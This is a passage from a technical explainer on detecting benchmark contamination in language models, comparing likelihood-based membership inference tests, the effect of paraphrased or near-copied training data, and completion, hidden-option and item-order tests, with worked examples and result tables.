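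The most damaging evidence comes from a simple classifier that doesn't use the model at all, which Das and colleagues trained on the words in WikiMIA articles. *CheckMIABench* reports that, at a false positive rate of 5%, the classifier correctly identified 94.7% of the older articles, far more than the best likelihood test did.

The same problem affects one of the best-known applications of Min-K%. To set a threshold for GPT-3, Shi, Ajith and colleagues used 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% separated excerpts from the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. At the chosen threshold, it flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 of 100 copyrighted books. Those books may well have been in the training data, but because the two groups also differed in age, the threshold could partly be separating old prose from new. An auditor who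 compares last year's exam questions with this year's runs the same risk.

*CheckMIABench* removes the difference in dates by taking a model partway through training and comparing texts already used with texts not yet used. Developers shuffle the data beforehand, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. On this split, neither word-based classifiers nor the likelihood tests did significantly better than guessing.

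### Newer tests

Recent work has tried to get more out of the same probabilities. Ke and colleagues subtract part of the model's uncertainty from the loss of each token:

ℓₜ − λhₜ, with λ = 0.5

Here hₜ is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are plausible. It equals −μₜ in the formula for Min-K%++, so the two methods make a similar correction. For the two tokens of probability 0.2 above, the adjusted losses are 1.36 when the model had a clear favourite and −0.39 when it did not. The final score averages over the first occurrence of each token, since repeated tokens are easier to predict. The method reached an average AUC of 0.696 on WikiMIA, against 0.679 for the next-best method, and 0.628 on a similar set from Stack Exchange. Both sets separate old texts from new ones, so these figures may be too high.

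Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, use the model as its own reference. They raise every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to 1. With τ = 0.5, token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, roughly as if the model had overfitted. One version of their score is the average change in the log probability of the text's actual tokens, and a rise counts as evidence that the model was trained on the text. Testers don't have to find a suitable second model, but they still have to choose τ.

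Other researchers have gone back to reference models and trained their own. The test that Hayes and colleagues scaled up, LiRA, uses 128 of them, each trained on a random half of a data pool. For any given text, about half of the models have therefore trained on it and the others have not. The auditor fits one curve to the losses of each group and computes

(likelihood of the examined model's loss if it trained on the text) / (likelihood of that loss if it did not)

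For models trained with one pass over the recommended amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion. More reference models would probably not help much, because going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Many predictions for individual texts could also flip with the order of the training data.

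Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, argue that one score for a whole text hides where the signal is. They score every token separately:

log(pₜ / qₜ) + D(q ‖ p)

Here qₜ is the average probability that the reference models assign to the token, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the examined model's predictions at that position differ from theirs. The text's score is the average of its token scores. For a benchmark item, token scores might show whether the signal comes from the answer or from stock phrases in the question, but the method still needs reference models.

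*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest recent comparison of practical tests, evaluated 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It matched the seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A classifier using only the words had an AUC of about 0.5, the chance level expected for matched texts. The best likelihood test was zlib, one of the oldest, with an average AUC of 0.68.

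| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data, and post-training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Min-K%++ did clearly worse than Min-K% because of its extra step. Tests trained on labelled examples did no better than zlib, with a best average of 0.68, and got worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on. The average over all the unsupervised tests rose with model size from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

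These AUCs may be too high, because the researchers discarded unseen texts that shared 20% or more of their 13-grams with the training data, and a similar filter had raised the AUCs on MIMIR. They also ran the tests on texts they had not matched, which moved the AUC up or down by as much as 0.42, depending on the test and the source. On one set of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. Badly chosen comparison texts can therefore hide contamination or create a false impression of it.

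For ordinary pretraining text, then, the signal is small even when the auditor has the exact wording.

### Where the signal is stronger

The mid-training scores in *OLMo-Detect* are high mainly because of GSM8K. The better tests averaged an AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K problems and 0.61 on mathematical questions from Stack Exchange, which came from the same stage of training. The five best tests averaged 0.97 on GSM8K with the largest OLMo 2 model and 0.99 with the OLMo 3 model of the same size.

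This matters here because benchmarks consist of this kind of curated item. Shi, Xiang and colleagues concluded that repetition does not explain the result. Each GSM8K problem occurred six times in the training data, but a set of GSM8K problems with worked solutions occurred 1.25 times on average and had an AUC of 0.90. General web pages occurred nine times and had an AUC of 0.62. However, counts of exact occurrences would not include reworded versions of the same problems, which could still be part of the explanation.

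The choice of test also matters more on such items. ReCaLL, a method that measures how much a prefix of unseen text disrupts the model's predictions, had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, meaning it ranked unseen problems as more likely training data than seen ones 90% of the time. The researchers think the prefix served as a worked example of the rigid GSM8K format and so improved the predictions it was supposed to disrupt.

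Fine-tuning can also leave a strong signal. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, planted 100 GSM8K problems among 300 others and fine-tuned a Pythia model with 410 million parameters for three passes. Sela then used perplexity and Min-K% to distinguish the planted problems from 100 unseen ones, with a threshold chosen to suit the data. When training adjusted all the parameters, both tests classified every problem correctly, even with only one copy of each planted problem in the training set.

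The result was very different for LoRA, a widely used method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of added parameters. In the lightest version, where the added parameters equalled 0.19% of the model's parameter count, accuracy was 58% for perplexity and 60% for Min-K%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on ten copies of each problem raised these figures to 78% and 77%. Accuracy also varied with the type of item. With full fine-tuning on one copy of each HumanEval task, it was 64% for perplexity and 73% for Min-K%.

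## What rewording does to likelihood scores

In all of those tests, the auditor scored the exact text the model had trained on. When the training data contains only a reworded copy of a benchmark item, an auditor who scores the official wording is scoring a different sequence of tokens. Training on the copy may still raise the probability of the official wording, but usually by much less. A small rise is hard to notice because items differ so much in how predictable they are.

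### What carries over from one wording to another

Training on the ducks paraphrase raises the probability that a model gives to "produce" where the official question has "lay". The probabilities of all next tokens must sum to 1, so the total for the other tokens falls by the same amount. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.3 for "lay" and 0.05 for "produce". If training raises "produce" to 0.24 and lowers every alternative in proportion, "lay" falls to 0.24 and its loss rises by 0.22. At this position, training on the paraphrase has made the official question look slightly less like training data.

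At other positions, training on the paraphrase raises the likelihood the model gives to the official wording. Both versions continue with "16 eggs" and contain "muffins for her friends", so the model becomes more confident about those words. Paraphrases often keep names, numbers and short stock phrases, and the model may also learn facts that make later words easier to predict.

The ten-word passage from the ducks problem shows how these effects might combine. In the earlier example, verbatim training raised the probabilities of "bakes" and "muffins", which lowered the passage's average loss by 0.30. Suppose that training on the paraphrase doubles the probability of "muffins", from 0.05 to 0.1, and changes nothing else. The average loss then falls by 0.07.

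A model can recall facts from its training data even when the wording changes a great deal. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models from scratch after inserting chosen texts into the training data a known number of times. For two of the models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, they inserted varied paraphrases of made-up biographies instead of exact copies. These models could still supply personal details when prompts were worded differently. When the biographies had appeared many times, the larger model was better at supplying details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies.

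The same two models were also trained on paraphrased MMLU questions, but they failed to answer the originals. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, got large gains from fine-tuning on paraphrases.

Exposure to one form of an item can reduce a model's accuracy on another form. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two candidate words, into training data as either completed sentences or multiple-choice questions. They counted the answer with the lower loss as the model's choice. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the completed-sentence version fell as the number of copies rose. A test that uses lower loss on the correct text as evidence of exposure would therefore be misleading here, indicating less exposure when there was more.

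### A small shift among large differences

A simple model shows how the size of the carry-over affects a membership test. The test uses a score that is higher for more suspicious texts, such as the average loss with its sign reversed. In the model, unseen items' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and exposure raises the mean by d without changing the spread.

The AUC is the chance that a random exposed item scores higher than a random unseen one. The difference between two such scores also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is d, and its standard deviation is s√2 because the two variances add up. Therefore

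AUC = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If the auditor allows 1% false positives, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of the unseen items, and the true positive rate is Φ(d/s − 2.33). The table uses s = 0.6.

| Shift d | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 25% |
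| 0.5 | 0.72 | 6.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 1.2% |

If verbatim training produces a shift of 0.5 and only a tenth of it carries over to the official wording, the AUC drops from 0.72 to 0.52. The model has still changed, but the differences between items hide the change.

Those differences can be very large in practice. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average loss of 1.96 on training texts and 2.22 on unseen ones for a clinical language model. That is a shift of about 0.25, but the AUC was only 0.539. For the formula to give this result, s would have to be about 1.8, three times the value in the table. (Real losses need not follow a normal distribution, so this is only a rough estimate.)

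Average loss and perplexity are both affected by the full spread between items, s, which a reference-based score is meant to reduce. If the score cuts s from 0.6 to 0.2, the AUC for a shift of 0.5 rises from 0.72 to 0.96, but the AUC for a shift of 0.05 rises only from 0.52 to 0.57. A good reference model therefore helps much more with verbatim copies than with reworded ones. The reference model also must not have been trained on any version of the item, including reworded ones.

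The effect of rewording on Min-K% depends on which tokens are the least probable. In the ducks passage, verbatim training raised the score by 1.15. Under the assumption above, training on the paraphrase raises it by only 0.35, because "bakes" stays as improbable as before. Improbable tokens are often an author's less common word choices, such as "remainder", which someone rewording the question is likely to replace. A paraphrase normally keeps unusual names and numbers, so Min-K% may retain more of its signal when those are the least probable tokens.

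Rewording undermines the neighbourhood comparison more directly. If the model was trained on an altered version of an item, the official wording is just another neighbour of that version, and there is little reason to expect its loss to stand out.

### When training covers only the answers

During fine-tuning, developers often compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The model learns to produce the answer when given the question, but it isn't trained to predict the question itself. The probabilities of the question's tokens change only as a side effect, because the same parameters produce all of the model's predictions. Even training on an exact copy of the ducks question could have little effect on the model's loss on its 52 words, and training on a paraphrase would presumably have less.

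An auditor can instead score the answer, given the official question. Rewording should affect this score less, since the answer to the paraphrase is also $18. However, that answer is only a few tokens long, and any model that can do the arithmetic gives them a high probability, so the auditor can't easily distinguish exposure from ability.

A worked solution has many more tokens to score, but the training data may contain a different solution from the official one, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on solutions by Claude. The auditor is then again scoring wording that the model did not train on.

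### Rewording at test time

Duan and colleagues altered passages from the training data of the Pythia models and measured how often membership tests still flagged them. They set each test's threshold so that it flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of genuinely unseen passages. If altered passages scored like ordinary unseen text, a test with the 10% threshold would flag about 10% of them.

The passages were altered in three ways. In the first, 1, 10 or 25 random tokens were replaced with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. In the second, 5% of the tokens were replaced with substitutes proposed by BERT that fitted the context. In the third, GPT-4 paraphrased each passage in a different style while keeping its details. The table gives the percentage of altered passages flagged at the 10% threshold.

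| Alteration | Source of text | LOSS | Reference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random token | arXiv | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5% of tokens, similar meaning | arXiv | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| | Wikipedia | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 paraphrase | arXiv | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| | Wikipedia | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| | Hacker News | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Every figure is below 10%, so the altered training passages looked less like training data than ordinary unseen passages did. Losing the benefit of memorisation cannot explain this. That benefit was small, since the tests barely detected even the unaltered passages, and losing all trace of training would only make a passage look unseen, which would put the figures near 10%.

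The alterations must have raised the loss. A random token is very unlikely in its context and also makes the following tokens harder to predict. BERT's substitutes fit better, and the tests flagged more of those passages. The GPT-4 paraphrases of Hacker News threads also used a different layout for the comments, which probably raised their loss further. The reference-based score partly corrects for this, because altering a text also raises the reference model's loss.

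It is hard to see how a single random token could reduce the share flagged to zero in passages this long. Suppose the token adds 20 to the total loss of a 250-token passage, including its effect on later tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.08, which, with s = 0.6, should reduce the share flagged from 10% to about 8%. To reduce it to zero, the token would have to add about 300 to the total loss. The figures for 25 random tokens and for paraphrases are more plausible, since those changes affect much more of the text.

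Measuring how much memorisation survives an alteration requires altering the seen and unseen passages in the same way and comparing the two altered groups. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* reports an AUC of 0.540 for a loss test that uses paraphrases, almost the same as the 0.539 for the original wording. This is weak evidence that paraphrasing doesn't weaken the test, because the result for the original wording was already close to guessing and left hardly any signal to lose.

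Duan and colleagues' figures probably overstate the problem for an auditor who scores official benchmark questions, because those questions are normal prose written by people, with no random words swapped in. If the model trained on a paraphrase, the worst likely outcome is that the official item scores much like any other unseen item.

### Rewording before training

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether membership inference could serve as evidence against a developer who had reworded copyrighted texts before training on them.

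One study fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three epochs on passages from five parts of the Pile. Some models trained on the original passages and others on paraphrases, but the tests always scored the originals. Three language models each wrote a set of paraphrases, each set was used to fine-tune a separate model, and the results are averages over the three. In a further version, the paraphrases also left out factual details such as names, numbers and dates, along with headings and similar structure.

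The table shows the AUCs on papers from arXiv after fine-tuning with LoRA. The average covers eight tests.

| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on paraphrases | Details also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.685 | 0.602 | 0.559 |
| Zlib | 0.682 | 0.602 | 0.562 |
| Min-K% | 0.579 | 0.546 | 0.524 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.533 |
| Reference-based | 0.842 | 0.693 | 0.632 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

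The other four sources show the same pattern, with average AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69 for originals, 0.56 to 0.60 for paraphrases and 0.52 to 0.54 with details removed. Differences in date or vocabulary are unlikely to explain these results, because the tests did no better than guessing before fine-tuning, and a classifier that used only the words of the passages scored between 0.498 and 0.528.

The reference-based test had the highest AUC on the originals and lost the most AUC after paraphrasing, but the same loss of separation can change AUC by different amounts depending on where it starts. Solving the formula above for d/s, the shift measured in standard deviations, gives 1.42 on the originals and 0.71 after paraphrasing for the reference-based test, and 0.68 and 0.37 for the loss test. If the normal model is roughly right, both tests lost about half of their separation on the arXiv papers.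 The reference-based test remained better because it started with less variation between items.

For benchmarks, the relevant comparison is between 0.68 and 0.60, because a reworded copy of a GSM8K problem keeps its numbers. The results with details removed matter less, since a problem without its numbers is a different problem, and training on it could not teach the model the answer.

Ertan and colleagues also tested whether the models trained on paraphrases had learned the content, by asking them questions about it and having three language models grade the answers. On the arXiv papers, the scores were 45.7 before fine-tuning, 47.0 after training on the originals, 53.1 after training on paraphrases and 52.8 after training on paraphrases that also lacked the details. Measured knowledge therefore did not fall along with the AUC.

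This evidence is weaker than the AUCs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the arXiv score by only 1.3 points, so the measure responds weakly to learning from the originals. Graders may also prefer the style of a model trained on text from other language models. The pattern does not hold for every kind of text. On general web pages, the score dropped from 51.6 to 49.4 with paraphrases and to 45.2 with details removed, about where it had been before fine-tuning. On Hacker News, it dropped from 45.0 to 39.3 with details removed.

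Full fine-tuning left a much stronger signal. Training on paraphrases still reduced the AUC, but it remained between 0.7 and 0.8, higher than most membership tests achieve on verbatim pretraining text. A reworded copy can therefore leave more evidence than an exact one if the model trains on it enough. Three passes over a small collection is much heavier exposure than a typical document gets in pretraining.

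Ertan and colleagues do not consider even these AUCs good evidence about a particular text. They call a test robust if rewording a text without changing its meaning moves its score by less than some small amount ε, so that a score further than ε from the threshold stays on the same side of it. They argue that rewording shifts scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable, even when texts the model was trained on still rank higher on average. This objection is reasonable in a court case, where the accused may have reworded the text on purpose. It has less force for a researcher who only wants to know whether a benchmark as a whole shows signs of exposure.

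### Near-copies and shared wording

A training set may contain many near-copies of the same item. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured their combined effect using invented passages of about 100 tokens. They inserted ten versions of one passage into each of 100 books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books for one pass. One version was the original, and in the other nine they replaced a set number of tokens, usually with words that fitted the context.

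The original's score is the model's loss on it divided by the loss of a second model. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. The table shows the results for near-copies, with the replacements either at random positions or spread evenly. The last column gives the average length of the longest run of tokens that any two of the ten versions shared.

| Tokens replaced | AUC, random positions | AUC, even spacing | Longest shared run, even spacing |
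|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 6 |

With 16 evenly spaced replacements, most versions no longer shared a run of 13 tokens, but together they still raised the AUC well above that of a single copy. A likelihood test can therefore detect the effect of near-copies that a 13-gram search would not match to one another.

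The formula for AUC gives a rough measure of how much each set of near-copies contributed. Going from one exact copy to ten raised d/s from about 0.32 to 1.81. Nine near-copies with four replacements each produced about 85% of that increase, and nine with 32 random replacements each, which changed a third of the words, produced about 23%.

The experiment favoured the test. The training data always included the original once, so none of these AUCs is for a model trained only on altered versions. The researchers also chose invented passages of nearly equal perplexity, which kept the variation between items unusually small. Real benchmark questions vary much more, so the same shift would give a lower AUC.

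*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a later and larger study, expresses the effect of a near-copy as a fraction, ρ, of the effect of an exact copy. If ρ is 0.5, two near-copies help the test as much as one exact copy. The researchers continued the pretraining of four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, again including the original passage each time. ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10 of 100 tokens replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 with 50 replaced.

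Tests on one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, covered other kinds of change. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens of the passage gave a ρ of 0.83. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the training data gave 0.48, so the model had learned some of the connections between the pieces despite the inserted tokens.

Changing the order had a larger effect. When the researchers shuffled short pieces of the passage so that 10% of all pairs of tokens were in reverse order, ρ dropped to about 0.53. Even extensive shuffling did not reduce ρ to zero. With ten-token pieces kept intact and half of all pairs reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the same pieces scattered separately. These results matter for paraphrases that move clauses, as the ducks paraphrase does.

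Preserving the meaning made little difference. Replacing 10 tokens with words that fitted the context gave a ρ of 0.65, while replacing them with random words gave 0.54. Replacing five more tokens with fitting words lowered ρ from 0.65 to 0.52, a slightly larger drop than the one caused by using random words.

Three language models then paraphrased the passages freely. The table shows the average number of single tokens and four-token runs that the paraphrases shared with the original passages.

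| Paraphrases by | Shared tokens | Shared runs of four | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's paraphrases contributed most, but they also kept the most of the original wording. Replacing 20 of the 100 tokens with random words, which badly damages the meaning, gave the same ρ of 0.34. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly memorised shared tokens and that shared meaning probably had a limited role.

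The ducks paraphrase keeps about 6% of the original's four-word runs, close to the 8% of four-token runs that the Llama paraphrases keep. If the same relationship held, about eight such paraphrases would add as much to a likelihood score as one exact copy. A Chinese translation would share little with the original except the numbers, so it should add even less.

That estimate is rough because it rests on three paraphrasing models and one small target model, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch may retain more meaning. The invented passages may also have had little specific content to learn. A maths problem, by contrast, has numbers, a method and an answer, which could help a model predict another wording of the same problem.

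### Evidence about a benchmark and evidence about an item

A shift in score that is too small to identify any one exposed item can still be detected by averaging over many items. If an auditor compares the average scores of N exposed items and N unseen ones, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/N), where s is the standard deviation of scores within each group. With s = 0.6 and a shift of 0.05, each group needs about 1,150 items for the difference to be twice its standard error, which is moderate statistical evidence. With a shift of 0.5, each group needs only 12.

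The larger sample doesn't make it easier to tell whether a particular item was exposed. A random exposed item still scores higher than a random unseen one only 52% of the time. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the auditor would flag about 14 of the 1,150 exposed items and 12 of the 1,150 unseen ones. Removing the flagged items from the benchmark would discard almost as many unseen items as exposed ones and leave nearly all the exposed items in place.

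Ertan and colleagues' experiment shows the same gap between ranking and identification. On the arXiv papers, the average true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 6% for originals to 3% for paraphrases, and to 1% with the details removed. The average AUC in that last condition was still 0.55, but at the 1% false positive threshold the tests flagged exposed passages no more often than unseen ones.

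A test with a 3% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate can be of little use when exposure is rare. If 100 of 2,000 candidate texts had paraphrases in the training data, an auditor would expect three correct flags and 19 false ones. If 1,000 of the 2,000 had been exposed, the auditor would expect 30 correct flags and 10 false ones. What a score implies about an item therefore depends on how common exposure is, which the auditor usually does not know.

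Averaging also requires a very well matched comparison group, because a larger sample does not remove bias. If the unseen questions are harder to predict by 0.05 for some other reason, the auditor will find a difference of 0.05 even without contamination. A mismatch this small would not obscure a shift of 0.5, but it might obscure the small shift left by a reworded copy.

Ertan and colleagues suggest another way to collect more evidence, which is to score several paraphrases of the suspect text and combine the results. Shilov and colleagues had already tried something similar with their near-copies, and it should have been easy because they knew every altered version in the training data. With eight tokens replaced, scoring the original alone gave an AUC of 0.840, and averaging the scores of all ten versions gave 0.828. With 32 replaced, the best combination gave 0.692, compared with 0.682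 for the original alone, a difference well within the margin of error. They think the loss on the original already reflects what the model learned from the near-copies, so the extra scores mostly repeat the same information. Their experiment does not show whether combining scores would help when the original wording was never in the training data.

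## Tests based on completing the text or recalling its order

An auditor can also check whether the model reproduces something specific to the benchmark, such as the rest of a question, a wrong answer option or the order of the items. Most of these tests need only the model's text output, so outsiders can run them on closed models. They also require stronger memorisation than likelihood tests do, because the model usually has to write the text out, not just assign it a somewhat higher probability after training.

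### Completing a benchmark item

The simplest of these tests gives the model the first part of an item and compares its continuation with the original text. The test assumes that a model can finish a text if and only if it trained on that text.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, made the prompt more specific. In their "guided instruction", they named the dataset and the split (training or test), gave the start of an item and any label it had, and told the model to finish the item exactly as in the dataset. They tried ten random items per split and called the split contaminated if a GPT-4 judge found one exact match or two near-exact ones. As a check, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and it then exactly reproduced at least one item from each.

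This rule agreed with human experts on all 14 dataset splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of the 14 for GPT-3.5. But the experts judged completions by the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match but does not show whether a match proves exposure.

One of the paper's own examples comes from WNLI, a dataset about ambiguous pronouns in which the second sentence of an item repeats part of the first with the pronoun replaced. GPT-4's prompt contained a text about a dog chasing a cat up a tree, which included the words "It waited at the top", and a label indicating that the second sentence follows from the first. GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", an exact match, but anyone who knows the format could write that sentence without having seen the item.

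Golchin and Surdeanu also compared completions with and without the dataset's name in the prompt, and argued that only contamination could explain a significant improvement when the name was included. However, the name may help only by indicating which format to use. Without it, GPT-4 finished the cat item with a longer sentence of its own. Datasets made from news articles, such as AG News and XSum, pose another problem, because a model may be able to complete an item if it was trained on a copy of the article from another source.

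### Sampling many continuations

A model may produce a memorised text on one attempt and not on another. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, therefore sample 50 or 100 continuations from the first half of a text. Their N-Gram Coverage Attack scores each continuation by how much of the real second half it contains:

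coverage = (tokens of the real second half that lie in a shared run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the real second half)

In the main version, the text's score is the highest coverage that any continuation reaches.

The first half of the ducks problem ends with "She sells", which leaves 26 words. Suppose a model trained on the paraphrase continues in the paraphrase's wording, and coverage is measured in words instead of tokens. With L = 4, coverage is 31%, because the phrase "at the farmers' market" appears twice in the official text and accounts for eight of the 26 words. With L = 5, coverage is zero. Even the 31% is poor evidence, because a model that had seen neither version might well mention a farmers' market.

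The attack reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on Wikipedia articles split by date. Hallinan and colleagues built a harder set from old and recent versions of the same article summaries, which removes most of the difference in topic, and the AUC dropped to 0.57. On this set, the attack matched or beat the likelihood tests for all four sizes of the first LLaMA model, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.64. Its AUCs were higher on the fine-tuning data of the TÜLU models (0.72 to 0.85), but the unseen texts there came from different datasets, so differences in style may have helped.

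Yao and colleagues ran a completion test on the models they had trained on translated test sets. They gave each model an English question and measured how accurately it wrote the answer options. On MMLU, Llama 3 scored 10.0% before the extra training, 73.3% after training on the English test set, and between 2.3% and 4.8% after training on a translation. Of the 42 models trained on translations, 41 scored lower than the clean model they started from, possibly because the training made them less likely to continue in English.

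All 14 models trained on translated MMLU questions improved their scores on the original benchmark. An auditor comparing completion scores would have judged each of them less contaminated than the uncontaminated model.

### Recalling a wrong answer

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) introduced a test in which the auditor hides one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject helps a model answer the question correctly, but it shouldn't reveal which wrong answers the question's author chose.

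In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested whether six models could reproduce a hidden answer option in 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the option exactly 14.2% of the time and matched at least half of its tokens 45.8% of the time. In a second test, the models had to restore a word missing from the question, and succeeded 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar flagged a question if a model passed either test. They flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions and concluded that the models had memorised most of them.

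The figures don't support that conclusion, because the researchers assumed an unexposed model's scores instead of measuring them on unseen questions. They assumed chance scores of about 0% for an exact option, 5% for a partial match and 0% for the missing word. But some MMLU questions offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", and anyone who sees three of these can supply the fourth. Guessing a missing word from its context is also close to what language models learn to do in training.

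The result for DeepSeek-R1 looks like a measurement error. The model never restored an option or a word exactly, but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of memorisation, but it is more likely that their program failed to extract the answers from the model's output. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, where guessing gives 25%.

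In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the hidden-option test on public benchmarks and on questions newly generated from textbooks. The models guessed far fewer options correctly on the new questions, but they still guessed some. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the new questions, which may have made the wrong options easier for it to guess.

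The hidden-option test can also miss verbatim contamination. In a version run by Yao and colleagues, Llama 3 recovered 8.2% of hidden MMLU options before it was trained on the English test set and 4.8% afterwards, even though the trained model answered 98% of the questions correctly. Heavy training on plain text may have made the model worse at following the instruction to fill in a gap.

Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) tests whether a model can recognise a benchmark item rather than write it out. GPT-4 makes several variants of the item by changing some of its words, and the model has to pick the original from among them or choose "none". But a model trained on a paraphrase has seen none of the options, so there is little reason to expect it to pick the original. Hallinan and colleagues tested DE-COP, a similar quiz that uses paraphrased passages, and its AUC on their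 harder Wikipedia set was between 0.43 and 0.51.

### False negatives and false positives in completion

A failed completion is weak evidence that a model has not seen an item. The model may have trained on a reworded copy, or on an exact copy that it can't recite. A filter may also block the answer. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method, which is to ask the model for the first items of a dataset, and GPT-4 supplied none for any of the 14 splits. They suspect GPT-4's safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text were responsible.

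A successful completion is stronger evidence, but it can still be weak, because the model may be continuing predictable text or reciting a near-copy, as in Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment. A near-copy of a benchmark item is still contamination, so the serious false positives are items that a model can work out from the prompt or the format.

The most convincing completions are therefore long, verbatim and full of arbitrary details. To continue "Janet's ducks lay" with the exact wording of the official problem, a model has to produce 16 eggs, three eaten, four used for baking and a price of $2. If each number had ten equally plausible values, a model that knew all the other words would get all four numbers right only once in 10,000 attempts. Reproducing a spelling mistake from the original, or three wrong numerical options in their published order, would be just as hard to explain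 if the model had not seen the item.

An auditor can check this reasoning by running the same prompts on similar questions written after the model was trained. If the model completes many official items and none of the new ones, guessing is an unlikely explanation.

### Recalling the order of the items

Most benchmarks come as a file of items whose order has no meaning. Oren, Meister and colleagues based a test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. The auditor joins the items into one text in their published order, computes its log probability, and does the same for shuffled versions. Training on the file exposes a model to the items in their published order, so the model should assign that order a higher probability than most shuffles.

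Every version contains the same items, so it hardly matters how predictable each item is.

The test gives a valid p-value if the creators put the items in random order. For a model that never trained on the file, the published order is then just one more random shuffle, equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A benchmark with three items has six possible orders, so the published one comes first by luck one time in six. Real benchmarks have far too many orders to try, so the auditor draws m random shuffles and computes

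p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order has a log probability of −4,210 and the best of 19 shuffles has −4,215, no shuffle beats the published order, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If two shuffles had beaten it, p would be 3/20 = 0.15. Unlike any of the completion tests, this test guarantees that an auditor who accuses a model only when p is at most 0.05 will wrongly accuse no more than 5% of clean models, however those models behave.

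With 19 shuffles, though, p cannot fall below 0.05. Oren and colleagues therefore added a version that cuts the file into pieces, usually 50. For each piece, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order, and a t-test checks whether the mean difference is above zero. This version can give much smaller p-values because the published order only needs a consistently higher log probability than the average shuffle.

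They tried it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets. The test missed the three test sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared 10 to 100 times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In further runs, the test began to detect test sets at around four copies.

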